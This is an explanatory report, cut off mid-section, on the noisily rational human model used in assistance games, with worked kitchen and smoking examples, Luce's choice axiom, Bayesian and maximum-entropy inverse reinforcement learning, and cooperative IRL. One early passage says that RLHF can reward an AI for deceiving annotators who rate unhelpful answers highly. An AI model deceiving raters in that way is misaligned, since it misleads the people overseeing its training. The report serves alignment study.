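# The Boltzmann-rational human in assistance-game research

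## Assistance games and the noisily rational human

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that tries to help a person without knowing what the person wants. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, use these games to ask how a machine could learn someone's preferences while it works, mostly from what the person does. To do this, the machine needs a model of how the person's preferences affect their behaviour. Most papers adopted the *Boltzmann-rational* or *noisily rational* human, who picks better options exponentially more often. This rule predates assistance games and came to them from Luce's choice axiom in psychology, by way of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for working out goals from behaviour. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026)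 still call it the standard model of human decision-making.

### States, actions and values

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical description of a scene such as a person making coffee while a household robot stands by. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as beans in the tin, a cold kettle and an empty cup. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, such as grinding beans or opening a jar of instant coffee. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. For example, the kettle nearly always boils, but the old grinder sometimes jams. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every state, the action to take or a probability for each action. The *reward function* is a numerical score for what happens, and represents what the person wants.

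Rewards arrive step by step, so a good action can look bad at first. Suppose that grinding beans takes some effort, a reward of −1, and leads to a fresh cup worth 3. Instant coffee takes no effort and leads to a cup worth 1. Someone who considered only the first step would choose instant. The *Q-value* also counts the rewards that follow. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section on the value of an optimal policy, defines Q\*(s, a) as the expected value of doing action a in state s and then following the optimal policy. Grinding therefore has a Q-value of −1 + 3 = 2, and instant coffee has 0 + 1 = 1. Many models also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the fresh cup would count for 2.7 and grinding would have a Q-value of 1.7. This example omits the discount to keep the numbers whole.

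### What the robot sees

The robot does not know whether this person cares about fresh coffee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) describes a round of the game in three steps. The human observes the current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action, but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, which depends on the two actions and the hidden preference. In the kitchen, the person starts grinding, and the robot fetches a paper filter, clears away the jar of instant coffee, or stays where it is.

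"The same reward" here means reward for the human. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which set out the formal game from which later work started, notes that a robot which has learned that people want coffee in the morning should not start wanting coffee for itself. The robot's objective stays fixed while it learns what the human's reward consists of.

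Assistance games differ from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) observe in *AssistanceZero* that RLHF can encourage deception, because an annotator may rate an unhelpful answer highly. In an assistance game the score depends on the true hidden reward, so a robot gains nothing by fooling the person and has a reason to find out what the person wants before acting.

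The evidence for this can be almost anything people do. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) lists choices, inaction, commands, requests, and the artifacts and social structures that people leave behind. But none of it is evidence without an assumption about how people act on their preferences. Grinding beans suggests a taste for fresh coffee only if we assume that people who like fresh coffee grind beans more often than people who don't. If someone reliably did the opposite of what they wanted, grinding beans would suggest that they preferred instant coffee. So the robot needs a *human model*, an assumed rule that gives the probability of each human action for each possible reward function.

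Perfect rationality, the obvious model of the human, fails when people make mistakes. In Russell's example, a chess player makes a mistake that leads to a forced loss. A machine that saw the move and assumed the player was perfectly rational might well conclude that the player preferred to lose.

### The rule and its parameter

The noisily rational human is a way of letting the player make mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a recent assistance-game paper, give their simplest modelled human the usual rule:

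P(a) ∝ exp(β Q(a))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The probability of each option is its value of exp(β Q) divided by the sum of exp(β Q) over all available options, which form the *choice set*. The *rationality parameter* β is never negative and sets how strongly choices follow value.

With the kitchen's values of 2 and 1, and β = 1, the two exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72. The person grinds beans with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. At β = 0, both exponentials equal 1, so the person chooses each option half the time. At β = 5, the person chooses the better option 99.3% of the time. As β goes to infinity, the person always chooses the best option, or chooses with equal probability among the best if several tie.

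When there are only two options, just the difference between their values matters. Values of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. The formula then reduces to the logistic curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference)), which is the form that Horter and colleagues give for RLHF, where annotators compare two answers at a time. The size of the difference has a large effect:

| Difference in value | Better option chosen, β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
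|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 50% | 73.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 50% | 95.3% | over 99.99% |

A noisily rational person is more likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes its version as a human who occasionally makes the wrong decision in "unimportant" situations. This picture of human error is fairly generous, and convenient for a robot, because the worst mistakes are also the rarest.

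The rule is slightly odd when a task has many steps, because Q\* is calculated as if the person will choose the best actions from then on, even though the model has them continue to make mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) avoids this by computing the value of an action from what the agent expects to do next, noise included. Other papers apply the exponential once, to the total reward of a whole *trajectory* (a complete sequence of states and actions). The versions agree for a single choice like the one in the kitchen.

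Names for β vary too. On one slide of *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan calls it both the rationality coefficient and a "hacky hyperparameter", meaning a setting the researcher picks by hand. The 2026 paper *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* treats it as an index of one person's decision consistency. That may be the most literal name, since β measures how closely someone's choices track their values and nothing else about how well they think.

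The value of β also has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so choices alone cannot reveal both β and the reward scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, one the researcher already knows, and that the commonly used model sets β = 1.

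Some authors measure noise instead. The *noise level* τ is 1/β, so β = 5 is the same as τ = 0.2, and τ = 0 describes a person who never errs. *The Off-Switch Game* uses the letter β for this inverse quantity, so in that paper β = 0 means perfectly rational and β = ∞ means random. Its formulas appear below with τ in place of its β.

### From a choice to a belief

The Boltzmann rule gives the probability of a person's actions from their preferences. The robot has to infer preferences from actions, which it can do with Bayes' rule. It starts with a belief, which is a probability for each possible reward function. After seeing an action, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with that reward function would have taken that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) write the update in this form in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, using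 the Boltzmann formula for the chance of the action.

Option A is grinding beans, option B is using the jar, and the robot has two hypotheses. Under the first, the person prefers A by 1, as above. Under the second, the person prefers B by 1, because an instant cup is worth 2 and a fresh cup is worth only 2 minus 1 for the effort of grinding. The robot starts at even odds and sees the person choose A once.

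At β = 1, someone who prefers A chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers B mistakenly chooses A 27% of the time. The robot initially considered the two preferences equally likely, so after it sees the person choose A, the probability that they prefer A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73%. At β = 5, the same calculation gives 99.3%. At β = 0, the probability stays at 50%, because random choices reveal nothing about the person's preference.

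Each choice of A multiplies the robot's odds that the human prefers A by e^β, and each choice of B divides them by e^β. This factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 5. Five choices of A in a row at β = 1 therefore shift the odds as much as a single choice of A at β = 5.

The robot's starting belief also matters. If it had given "prefers A" only a 10% chance, one choice of A would raise this to 23% at β = 1 and to 94% at β = 5.

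The researcher's assumption about β can change what the robot does next, even when the person, the kitchen and the observed action are the same. Suppose clearing the jar away is worth 1 if the person wants fresh coffee, because it saves them a little trouble, and −4 if they don't, because they can no longer change their mind easily. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot starts from even odds and sees the person choose A once, clearing the jar has an expected value of about −0.34 at β = 1, so the robot should leave it alone. At β = 5 the expected value is about 0.97, so the robot should clear it away.

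Jeon and colleagues point out that as β goes to infinity, a choice becomes a constraint, and the robot can discard every reward function under which some other option would have been better. In Russell's chess game, this reasoning wrongly rules out the hypothesis that the player wanted to win. With a finite β, the robot keeps that hypothesis but gives it a lower probability.

The researcher does not have to fix β in advance. Dragan proposes that the robot keep a joint belief about the reward and β, and rely less on its model when the person's behavior looks too far from optimal.

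### Slips and systematic errors

Under the rule, errors are independent of one another. A person who prefers fresh coffee might, half awake, open the jar of instant one morning and grind beans as usual the next. The rule describes such slips well enough, and they do little harm to the inference. If the robot sees six mornings of grinding and one of instant coffee, the slip cancels one correct choice, and at β = 1 the remaining five leave the robot 99.3% confident that the person prefers fresh coffee.

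Evans and colleagues consider someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and who regrets it. This is a *systematic error*, one that recurs in the same direction. Suppose the robot again has two hypotheses, that the person prefers smoking by 1 and that they prefer not smoking by 1, and observes them for thirty days with β = 1. Each day of smoking multiplies the odds for "prefers smoking" by 2.7. By the end of the month, the odds favor this wrong hypothesis by about ten trillion to one.

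Assuming a noisier human slows this down but doesn't reverse it. With β = 0.1, the odds still favour the wrong hypothesis by about twenty to one after thirty days and about four hundred to one after sixty. For any β above zero, the rule makes people more likely to choose the option they prefer, so an option that someone takes every day is inferred to be the one they want.

Mathematically, this happens because the model treats a person's errors as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, show that in the trajectory version of the model, once the reward function and the current state are known, a person's earlier actions do not help to predict the next one. The model therefore counts thirty cigarettes as thirty separate pieces of evidence about what the smoker wants, even though a single habit may explain them all. Using a fixed β in RLHF makes the same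 assumption. According to Horter and colleagues, it treats departures from the reward as uniform random noise and does not account for bias.

Real people make both kinds of mistake, and it is rarely obvious to an observer which kind they are seeing. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the off-switch game, inverse reward design and reward-rational choice all use the noisily rational human, or something close to it, at some point. The question for each is how much of the result would still hold if the person behaved differently.

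## From Luce's choice axiom to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a single condition on people's choice probabilities from which the exponential formula follows with a little algebra. Economists and computer scientists later reached the same formula from other starting points. Researchers have interpreted its randomness as a regularity in choices, differences in taste between people, an expert's slips, or an observer's ignorance.

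### Luce's axiom

Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Someone who picks fresh coffee three times as often as instant should still do so when tea is also on the menu, although they will pick each kind of coffee less often.

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, state the axiom compactly. Let P(a, M) be the probability of choosing option a from menu M, and let M′ be any smaller menu inside M that also contains a. Then:

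P(a, M) = P(a, M′) × (total probability, in M, of the options in M′)

Under Luce's axiom, the chance of picking fresh coffee from the full menu equals the chance of picking any coffee from that menu times the chance of picking fresh coffee when only coffees are offered.

To derive the ratio rule, take the menu A of all the options, assume that none of them has probability zero, and call each option's probability in A its strength, v(a). Now apply the axiom with A as the large menu and any set S as the small one. It becomes v(a) = P(a, S) × (sum of the strengths in S), and dividing gives:

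P(a, S) = v(a) / (sum of v(b) over all options b in S)

*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) restates Luce's theorem that choices satisfy the axiom if and only if such strengths exist, and that the strengths are unique except for multiplication by a constant.

Every positive number is the exponential of some other number, so we can write each strength as v(a) = exp(u(a)). The ratio rule then becomes P(a) ∝ exp(u(a)), which is the Boltzmann rule with u(a) in place of β × Q(a). In the kitchen example at β = 1, grinding beans has a strength of 7.39 and instant coffee 2.72, the same exponentials as before. If we add tea with a Q-value of 0, its strength is 1 and its probability is 9%. The probability of grinding beans falls from 73% to 66.5% and that of instant coffee from 27% to 24.5%, but the odds between them stay at 2.72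 to 1.

Writing Luce's strengths as exponentials, exp(u(a)), only changes the notation. The strengths summarize choices and need not match what is good for the chooser or what the chooser wants on reflection. If someone smokes on nine occasions out of ten, smoking has nine times the strength of not smoking. A modeller makes a substantive assumption when they compute Q-values from a reward function and replace u(a) with β × Q(a). The formula then becomes a claim about how well people pursue their goals, and Luce's axiom does not support that claim.

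Luce's ratio rule described choices well early on, but so did its main rival, a theory the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed in 1927. In Thurstone's theory, choice depends on the difference between two strengths, each with normally distributed noise added. *Response Strengths and Choice Probability* (Bower, 1960) reported that the two theories fitted experiments on pairs of options about equally well. Their predictions generally differed by less than one percentage point, so an experimenter would have needed thousands of observations of each pair to reject either one. In one study that Bower cites, rats chose sugar over wheat 55% of the time and wheat over casein, a milk protein, 70% of the time. Under Luce's rule we can multiply the odds, (55/45) × (70/30) ≈ 2.85, which predicts that rats will choose sugar over casein 74% of the time, and the observed figure was 73.8%.

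Fit did not settle which rule was better, so Bower compared their convenience. The ratio rule was more convenient because it needed only one assumption and was "easier to work with mathematically". Bower also derived it from a model in which a rat at a fork in a maze looks back and forth between the two arms until it approaches one.

### Noise in the values

Thurstone's model also leads to Luce's rule if we change the distribution of the noise. Suppose each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, and the person picks the option with the highest total at that moment. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley showed that this gives exactly Luce's probabilities when the disturbances are independent and follow the double exponential distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The proof treats the choice as a race in which each option finishes after a random waiting time,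 at a rate equal to its strength. The chance that an option finishes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Yellott proved that when there are three or more options, no other distribution of independent, identically distributed disturbances gives Luce's probabilities.

Economists adopted this *random utility* model and interpreted the noise differently. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that a person who draws a new set of values for every choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but differing values, from which the experimenter picks one at random. Everyone in that population chooses perfectly. In the kitchen example, the 27% who take instant coffee would then be people who prefer it, and a robot that treated them as fresh-coffee drinkers making a mistake would be wrong about all of them. McFadden valued the model because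 it was easy to compute and consistent with ordinary economic theory, but he noted Gérard Debreu's objection that it gives two near-identical options too large a combined share of choices.

The same formula is used in several neighbouring fields. In game theory it underlies *quantal response equilibrium*, in which every player responds noisily to the other players' noisy behaviour. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note that neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists routinely fit it to data under the name "softmax". Cognitive scientists also use it in models of *inverse planning*, which propose that people infer one another's goals by assuming that others plan roughly rationally and working backwards from their actions.

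### An expert who sometimes slips

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first machine-learning algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000. These algorithms assumed a flawless expert and looked for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Usually, many reward functions meet this condition. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposed keeping all the candidates, giving each a probability, and updating these probabilities by Bayes' rule as the expert acts. This required the probability of each action under each reward function.

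They made two assumptions about the expert. The first is that the expert is trying to maximize total reward, and so is not, for example, trying things at random to explore. The second is that the expert follows a *stationary* policy, which does not change with time or with what happened earlier. They then wrote the probability of action a in state s, given reward function R, as:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)) / Z

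Here Z is the normalizing constant, and α is what this report calls β. Ramachandran and Amir describe α as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose high-value actions. Any formula that made better actions more likely would also fit the two assumptions. They say they chose the exponential because it "satisfies our assumptions and is easy to reason with". They cite neither Luce nor any evidence about human choice.

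The exponential form does make the calculation easier. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so a long record of behaviour enters the calculation as a single sum of Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir explore the possible reward functions with a random walk that uses only the ratio of probabilities between one candidate and the next. At each step, the program slightly changes the reward of one state and checks whether the best policy has changed. If it has, a few steps of replanning are usually enough. They prove that the walk converges quickly when the prior is uniform over a suitably small range of rewards. The proof depends on the exponential form because it makes the logarithm of the likelihood a sum of Q-values, which stays close enough to a linear function of the rewards for an existing convergence theorem to apply.

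Another of their theorems does not depend on the exponential. If a learner is uncertain about the reward function and wants a policy that loses as little as possible on average, it can average the candidate reward functions, weighted by probability, and plan as if the result were the true reward function. This holds for any distribution over rewards, however the learner obtained it.

This convenience causes two problems. The first is that the model treats errors as independent, which misleads the robot watching the smoker in the first section. Ramachandran and Amir justify multiplying the probabilities of separate actions on the grounds that the policy is stationary, but such a policy makes actions independent only for an observer who already knows it. The multiplication is valid only if the reward function and α together determine the probability of every action, as the Boltzmann formula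 assumes.

The other problem is the normalizing constant, Z. For a choice among actions, Z is the sum of exp(α Q\*) over those actions, so it depends on the reward function. The posterior formula in the 2007 paper drops Z as if it were the same for every reward function. As a result, a reward function that adds the same bonus to every state scores higher than one without the bonus, whatever the expert did. Versions that divide by Z, like the kitchen calculation above, do not have this problem.

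The 2007 experiments used simulated experts in randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One kind of expert learned by trial and error, and the researchers stopped it before it reached the optimal policy. The other planned a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than the task called for. Bayesian IRL came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less reward. Neither kind of expert followed the Boltzmann formula, so the method tolerated some misspecification, a mismatch between the human model and the real behaviour. But the experts were simulated and designed to be close to optimal.

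### Matching a driver without guessing

A year later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived the formula in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* without starting from a theory of choice. They wanted to predict drivers' routes. They described each road segment by *features* such as its type, its speed and the turn at its end. Adding these up along a path ζ gives the path's feature counts, f(ζ), for example six miles of highway, two miles of local road and three left turns. They assumed that a path's reward is a weighted sum of these counts, θ·f(ζ), with one weight in θ for each feature.

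The weights are unknown, and observed routes do not determine them. If every weight is zero, for instance, all routes are equally good and whatever the driver did was optimal. Pieter Abbeel and Ng had shown in 2004 that a learner can do as well as the driver without finding the weights. Because the reward is linear in the features, two drivers with the same average feature counts earn the same average reward, so the learner only needs to match the driver's average counts. This is still ambiguous, because many different patterns of driving have the same averages.

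A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose three routes lead to the same place, with no left turns, one left turn and two left turns, and are otherwise alike. A driver averages half a left turn per trip. All three rows of this table match that average:

| Pattern of driving | No turns | One turn | Two turns | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes the first two routes | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 |
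| Mixes the first and last routes | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.81 |
| Maximum entropy | 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 1.30 |

The first row rules out the two-turn route and the second rules out the one-turn route, although the average does not justify ruling out either. Ziebart and colleagues adopted the physicist E. T. Jaynes's 1957 principle of choosing, from all the probability distributions that fit the known facts, the one with the highest *entropy*, which measures how spread out a distribution is. They describe the result as "no more committed to any particular path than this constraint requires".

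The exponential comes out of the mathematics. We maximize the entropy, −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), subject to two conditions: the average feature counts must equal the driver's, and the probabilities must add up to 1. The standard method for such problems attaches a multiplier to each condition. Let θ stand for the multipliers on the features and λ for the multiplier on the total. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives:

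−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + λ = 0

Rearranging, and collecting everything that is the same for all paths into one constant Z(θ), gives:

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. In the example, the weight on a left turn is about −0.83, so each extra left turn multiplies a path's probability by e^−0.83 ≈ 0.43.

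This is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole trajectories, with β absorbed into the size of the weights. The weights entered the derivation as multipliers that make the averages match, and calling them rewards was a further step. Ramachandran and Amir used randomness to represent an expert who sometimes slips, but here it represents uncertainty about the driver's next route for an observer who knows only the averages. The driver might still follow a firm rule for every trip.

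### Finding the weights

For problems without chance events, the weights that solve the maximum-entropy problem are also the weights that make the observed paths most likely. The search for them is a convex problem, which means that a program can improve the weights little by little without getting stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The direction of improvement, or gradient, is simple:

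gradient = (driver's average feature counts) − (model's expected feature counts)

With a weight of 0 on left turns, the model in the example gives the three routes equal probability, which makes its average one left turn per trip. The driver averages half a turn, so the gradient is −0.5 and the program lowers the weight. It stops at a weight of −0.83, where the two averages match.

Computing the model's expected counts is the hard part, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Thirty successive junctions with two exits each allow over a billion routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by making two passes over the map.

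The backward pass gives each possible end point a total of 1, then works back through the map. For each action, it adds up the totals of the states the action can lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and multiplies the sum by the exponential of the current state's reward. A state's total is the sum of its actions' totals. After enough repetitions, a state's total reflects the exponentiated rewards of all the paths leading on from it. The probability of an action is its total divided by its state's total.

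The forward pass starts from the driver's initial position and uses these action probabilities to calculate how likely the driver is to be in each state at each step. Summing over the steps gives the expected number of visits to each road segment, and multiplying by the segment's features gives the expected feature counts for the gradient. The amount of computation grows with the size of the map and the length of the trip instead of the number of routes.

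Ziebart and colleagues note that on a map with loops, the sum of the weights of all paths can be infinite even when every state has a negative reward. This can happen when the number of long paths grows faster than their weights shrink. With the best-fitting reward weights, the sum is finite if every observed trip reaches its destination.

A deeper difficulty arises when an action can lead to several outcomes, because the exact distribution in the 2008 derivation is then generally intractable. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness in the outcomes has only a limited effect on behaviour, and used an approximation that multiplies exp(reward) by the probability of the outcomes along the path. The approximation can matter a good deal when a person faces a gamble. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for certain, and another gives 3 or −1 with equal chances. Both have an expected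 reward of 1, so a Boltzmann chooser who goes by expected value takes each half the time. The approximation averages the exponentials instead. This gives the gamble a weight of (e³ + e⁻¹)/2 ≈ 10.2 and the safe action a weight of e¹ ≈ 2.7, so the model predicts that people will take the gamble 79% of the time. If a robot used this model to interpret someone indifferent to risk, who takes the gamble only half the time, it would wrongly infer that the person dislikes whatever the gamble led to.

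Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the original argument for such problems heuristic and replace it with a rigorous one. They look for the distribution over paths that matches the driver's feature counts while staying as close as possible to what the environment's own randomness would produce. The result is the same formula, so the preference for gambles remains. They also found that the published algorithms only approximated the gradient in problems with chance events, which the original researchers confirmed. In Snoswell, Singh and Ye's experiments, an exact algorithm recovered rewards better. The preference for gambles had already motivated another version, maximum causal entropy IRL.

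### Single actions or whole paths

Ramachandran and Amir apply the exponential to each action, and Ziebart and colleagues apply it to each complete path. Luce's axiom holds in both models, but their options and predictions differ.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B. At A the driver can take route 3, or a road that later divides into routes 1 and 2. In the action-level model, the driver chooses between the two exits at A with equal probability, because both lead to equally good journeys. Route 3 therefore gets 50%, and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. In the path-level model, the driver chooses among the three whole routes, so each gets a third. The action-level model also gives different probabilities for the return trip, although the roads are the same.

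The action-level model can even make a worse route the most likely one. Suppose routes 1 and 2 each have a reward of 0.5, route 3 has a reward of 0, and β = 1. Under the action-level model, the driver takes the shared road 62% of the time, which leaves 31% for each of the better routes, and takes route 3 the other 38% of the time. The path-level model gives the better routes 38% each and route 3 23%. If drivers spread themselves evenly over three equally rewarding routes, an action-level learner would conclude that they liked route 3 less than the other two.

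We can also write the path-level model as a series of single choices. The probability of an action is its total from the backward pass divided by the state's total, which is a Boltzmann rule with the logarithm of the action's total in place of the Q-value. The Q-value depends only on the best way to continue, but the logarithm includes every way, so a second equally good road beyond the junction adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the value of heading that way. At the first junction, the path-level driver takes the shared road two-thirds of the time just because it divides later, though it is not obvious that a real driver would care about a spare road.

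Whether the path-level or the action-level model is closer to how people choose is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a commuter who picks a route before leaving home and a tourist who decides at every corner. Ziebart and colleagues preferred the path-level model partly for computational reasons, noting that action-level models can lead to difficult searches with several local optima.

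### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records they collected from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving around Pittsburgh. Their map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions, and they treated the problem as deterministic. Twenty-two features described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns.

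They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the models on a fifth of the rest and tested them on the other 7,403 trips. Each model had to predict a trip's route from its start and destination. To save time and limit loops, they trained the maximum-entropy model on comparisons within a class of "reasonably good" paths instead of all possible ones. Restricting the choice set in this way amounts to assuming that the drivers never considered the bad routes.

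The baselines were a planner that picked the fastest route, an action-level model, and *maximum margin planning*, which searches for weights that make the observed routes score clearly better than the alternatives but gives no probabilities. The researchers tested the action-level model twice, once with its most likely route and once with the route that scored best under its learned weights.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
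|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-level, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-level, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The differences were statistically significant, but the lead over the best action-level result was only about one percentage point of distance. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences by any of these methods, and modeling paths instead of actions added a little more. The path-level model had a clearer advantage in the probability it gave to the routes drivers took, with an average log probability of −6.85, against −7.91 for the action-level model. If these are natural logarithms, it gave a typical route almost three times the probability.

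The model also predicted where a driver was going. For each possible destination, it divided the total weight of all routes there from the driver's current position by the total weight of all routes there from the starting point, then multiplied the result by the destination's prior probability. If a driver has gone a long way west, the route so far would be a very inefficient way to reach the eastern suburbs, so destinations there become less probable. This is the same reasoning as in the kitchen example, with a destination in place of a taste for fresh coffee. It worked on data from real people, but the task was much easier because the map was known, there were only five candidate destinations, and experienced drivers do not often head the wrong way.

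### Imitation, prediction and values

In the 2008 method, once the learner's expected feature counts equal the driver's, the learner is guaranteed to perform as well as the driver "regardless of the actual reward weights". Let θ\* be the driver's true weights. The driver's average reward is θ\* times the driver's average counts, and the learner's is θ\* times the learner's average counts, so equal counts give equal average rewards. Because this holds for every possible θ\*, matching the counts does not identify the driver's true weights.

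The smoker from the first section shows how far the learned weight can be from the true one. Suppose this person smokes on 29 days out of 30 while wishing to quit, and the only feature is the number of days with a cigarette. The maximum-entropy learner gives smoking a weight of ln 29 ≈ 3.4 and predicts a cigarette tomorrow with a probability of 97%, which is about right. It also satisfies the guarantee, because a learner that smokes on 29 days out of 30 does exactly as well as the smoker by the smoker's own standards. Both do badly by those standards, because the smoker's true weight on cigarettes is negative.

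None of this is a defect for predicting taxi routes. A navigation system can predict that drivers will avoid left turns without identifying whether they dislike turning left, learned to avoid it from a colleague, or overestimate how long it takes. Ziebart and colleagues describe what they learned as the drivers' "collective utility function". Like McFadden's model, theirs describes a population. It uses one set of weights for 25 drivers, so it treats differences between them as noise, even if each driver was entirely consistent.

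The weights could still be the drivers' values. If people choose routes with probability proportional to exp(reward), and the features cover everything they care about, then with enough data the maximum-likelihood weights will approach the true ones, apart from differences that no choice could reveal. That conclusion depends entirely on this model of how people choose, which the maximum-entropy argument does not justify. Jaynes's principle is a rule for predicting a driver's next route without unwarranted assumptions, and it does not explain why drivers choose the routes they do.

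The difference matters when the learner has to do something other than copy the expert. Ramachandran and Amir distinguish *apprenticeship learning*, where the aim is to behave like the expert, from *reward learning*, where the aim is to learn the reward function itself. Reward learning is attractive partly because the learner can use the reward function to work out a new policy when the environment changes. But they left open how well this works when the learner's actions have different effects from the expert's. This is always true of a household robot. It can't drink the coffee, it may be able to carry things that the person can't, and it is there to do what the person has not done.

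## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, 2016

Standard IRL treats the person as acting alone while the learner watches. But a person with a new household robot usually knows that it is watching, and may want it to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to do it. It would be better to show the robot where the spare coffee is and what to do about a pot left too long on the hotplate. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game in which the person can benefit from teaching the robot this way.

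### The game

A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot, and these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world, which both players see | Beans, kettle, cup |
| Aᴴ, Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | Grinding beans; fetching a filter |
| T | The chance of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The grinder sometimes jams |
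| Θ | The possible values of θ, the reward parameter, which only the human sees | How much this person likes fresh coffee |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward, which is the same for both players | A fresh cup, minus the effort |
| P₀ | The starting probabilities of states and of θ, which both players know | How common a taste for fresh coffee is |
| γ | The discount factor | Coffee now or coffee later |

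Chance picks the starting state and θ, which never changes. At every step both players act and see what the other did.

The robot's policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the human's policy can also depend on θ. The definition doesn't otherwise specify how the human behaves. It contains no β and no rule that connects values to choices.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce a human model only when they solve the problem. They look for the *optimal policy pair*, the two policies that together earn the highest expected reward. The human in that pair makes no mistakes, knows how the robot will interpret each action, and gives up immediate reward whenever the information this gives the robot is worth more later. This is a more demanding standard than β = ∞ in the earlier models, where a perfect chooser only had to do a task such as making coffee well.

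### One planner for two players

Games with private information tend to produce a regress in which the robot guesses what the human wants, the human guesses what the robot believes, the robot guesses what the human thinks it believes, and so on. Known algorithms for solving such games in general take doubly exponential time. CIRL is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human knows and the robot does not.

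The proof replaces the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees what both players see but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, such as "grind beans if you like fresh coffee; otherwise open the jar". The human applies the rule in private, and the coordinator sees the resulting action. Because the coordinator wrote the rule, it can use Bayes' theorem to work out which values of θ remain plausible. A coordinator can imitate any pair of policies, and any coordinator's plan gives a pair of policies, so the best plan gives the optimal pair.

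The coordinator faces a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state. A standard theorem shows that the best plan in a POMDP depends only on the decision-maker's current belief about the hidden state. Here only θ is hidden, and the robot has seen the same actions as the coordinator, so the two have the same belief. There is therefore an optimal policy pair in which the robot's actions depend only on the present state and its belief about θ.

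To update its belief, the robot still needs the probability of each human action under each θ. Researchers assume these probabilities in Bayesian IRL, but in this theorem they come from the rule that the coordinator wrote for the human. The human model is therefore part of the solution, and the theorem applies only to people who follow the coordinator's plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality", and present the optimal pair of policies as the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, who in 2026 gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, use a similar benchmark when they compare their algorithms with the best joint policies in hindsight.

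The reduction also makes the list of possible moves very long, because the coordinator has to consider every decision rule. If each player has four actions and there are two possible values of θ, there are 4² = 16 rules for the human and 64 combined moves. With six values of θ, there are 16,384 combined moves.

### The expert who ignores the robot

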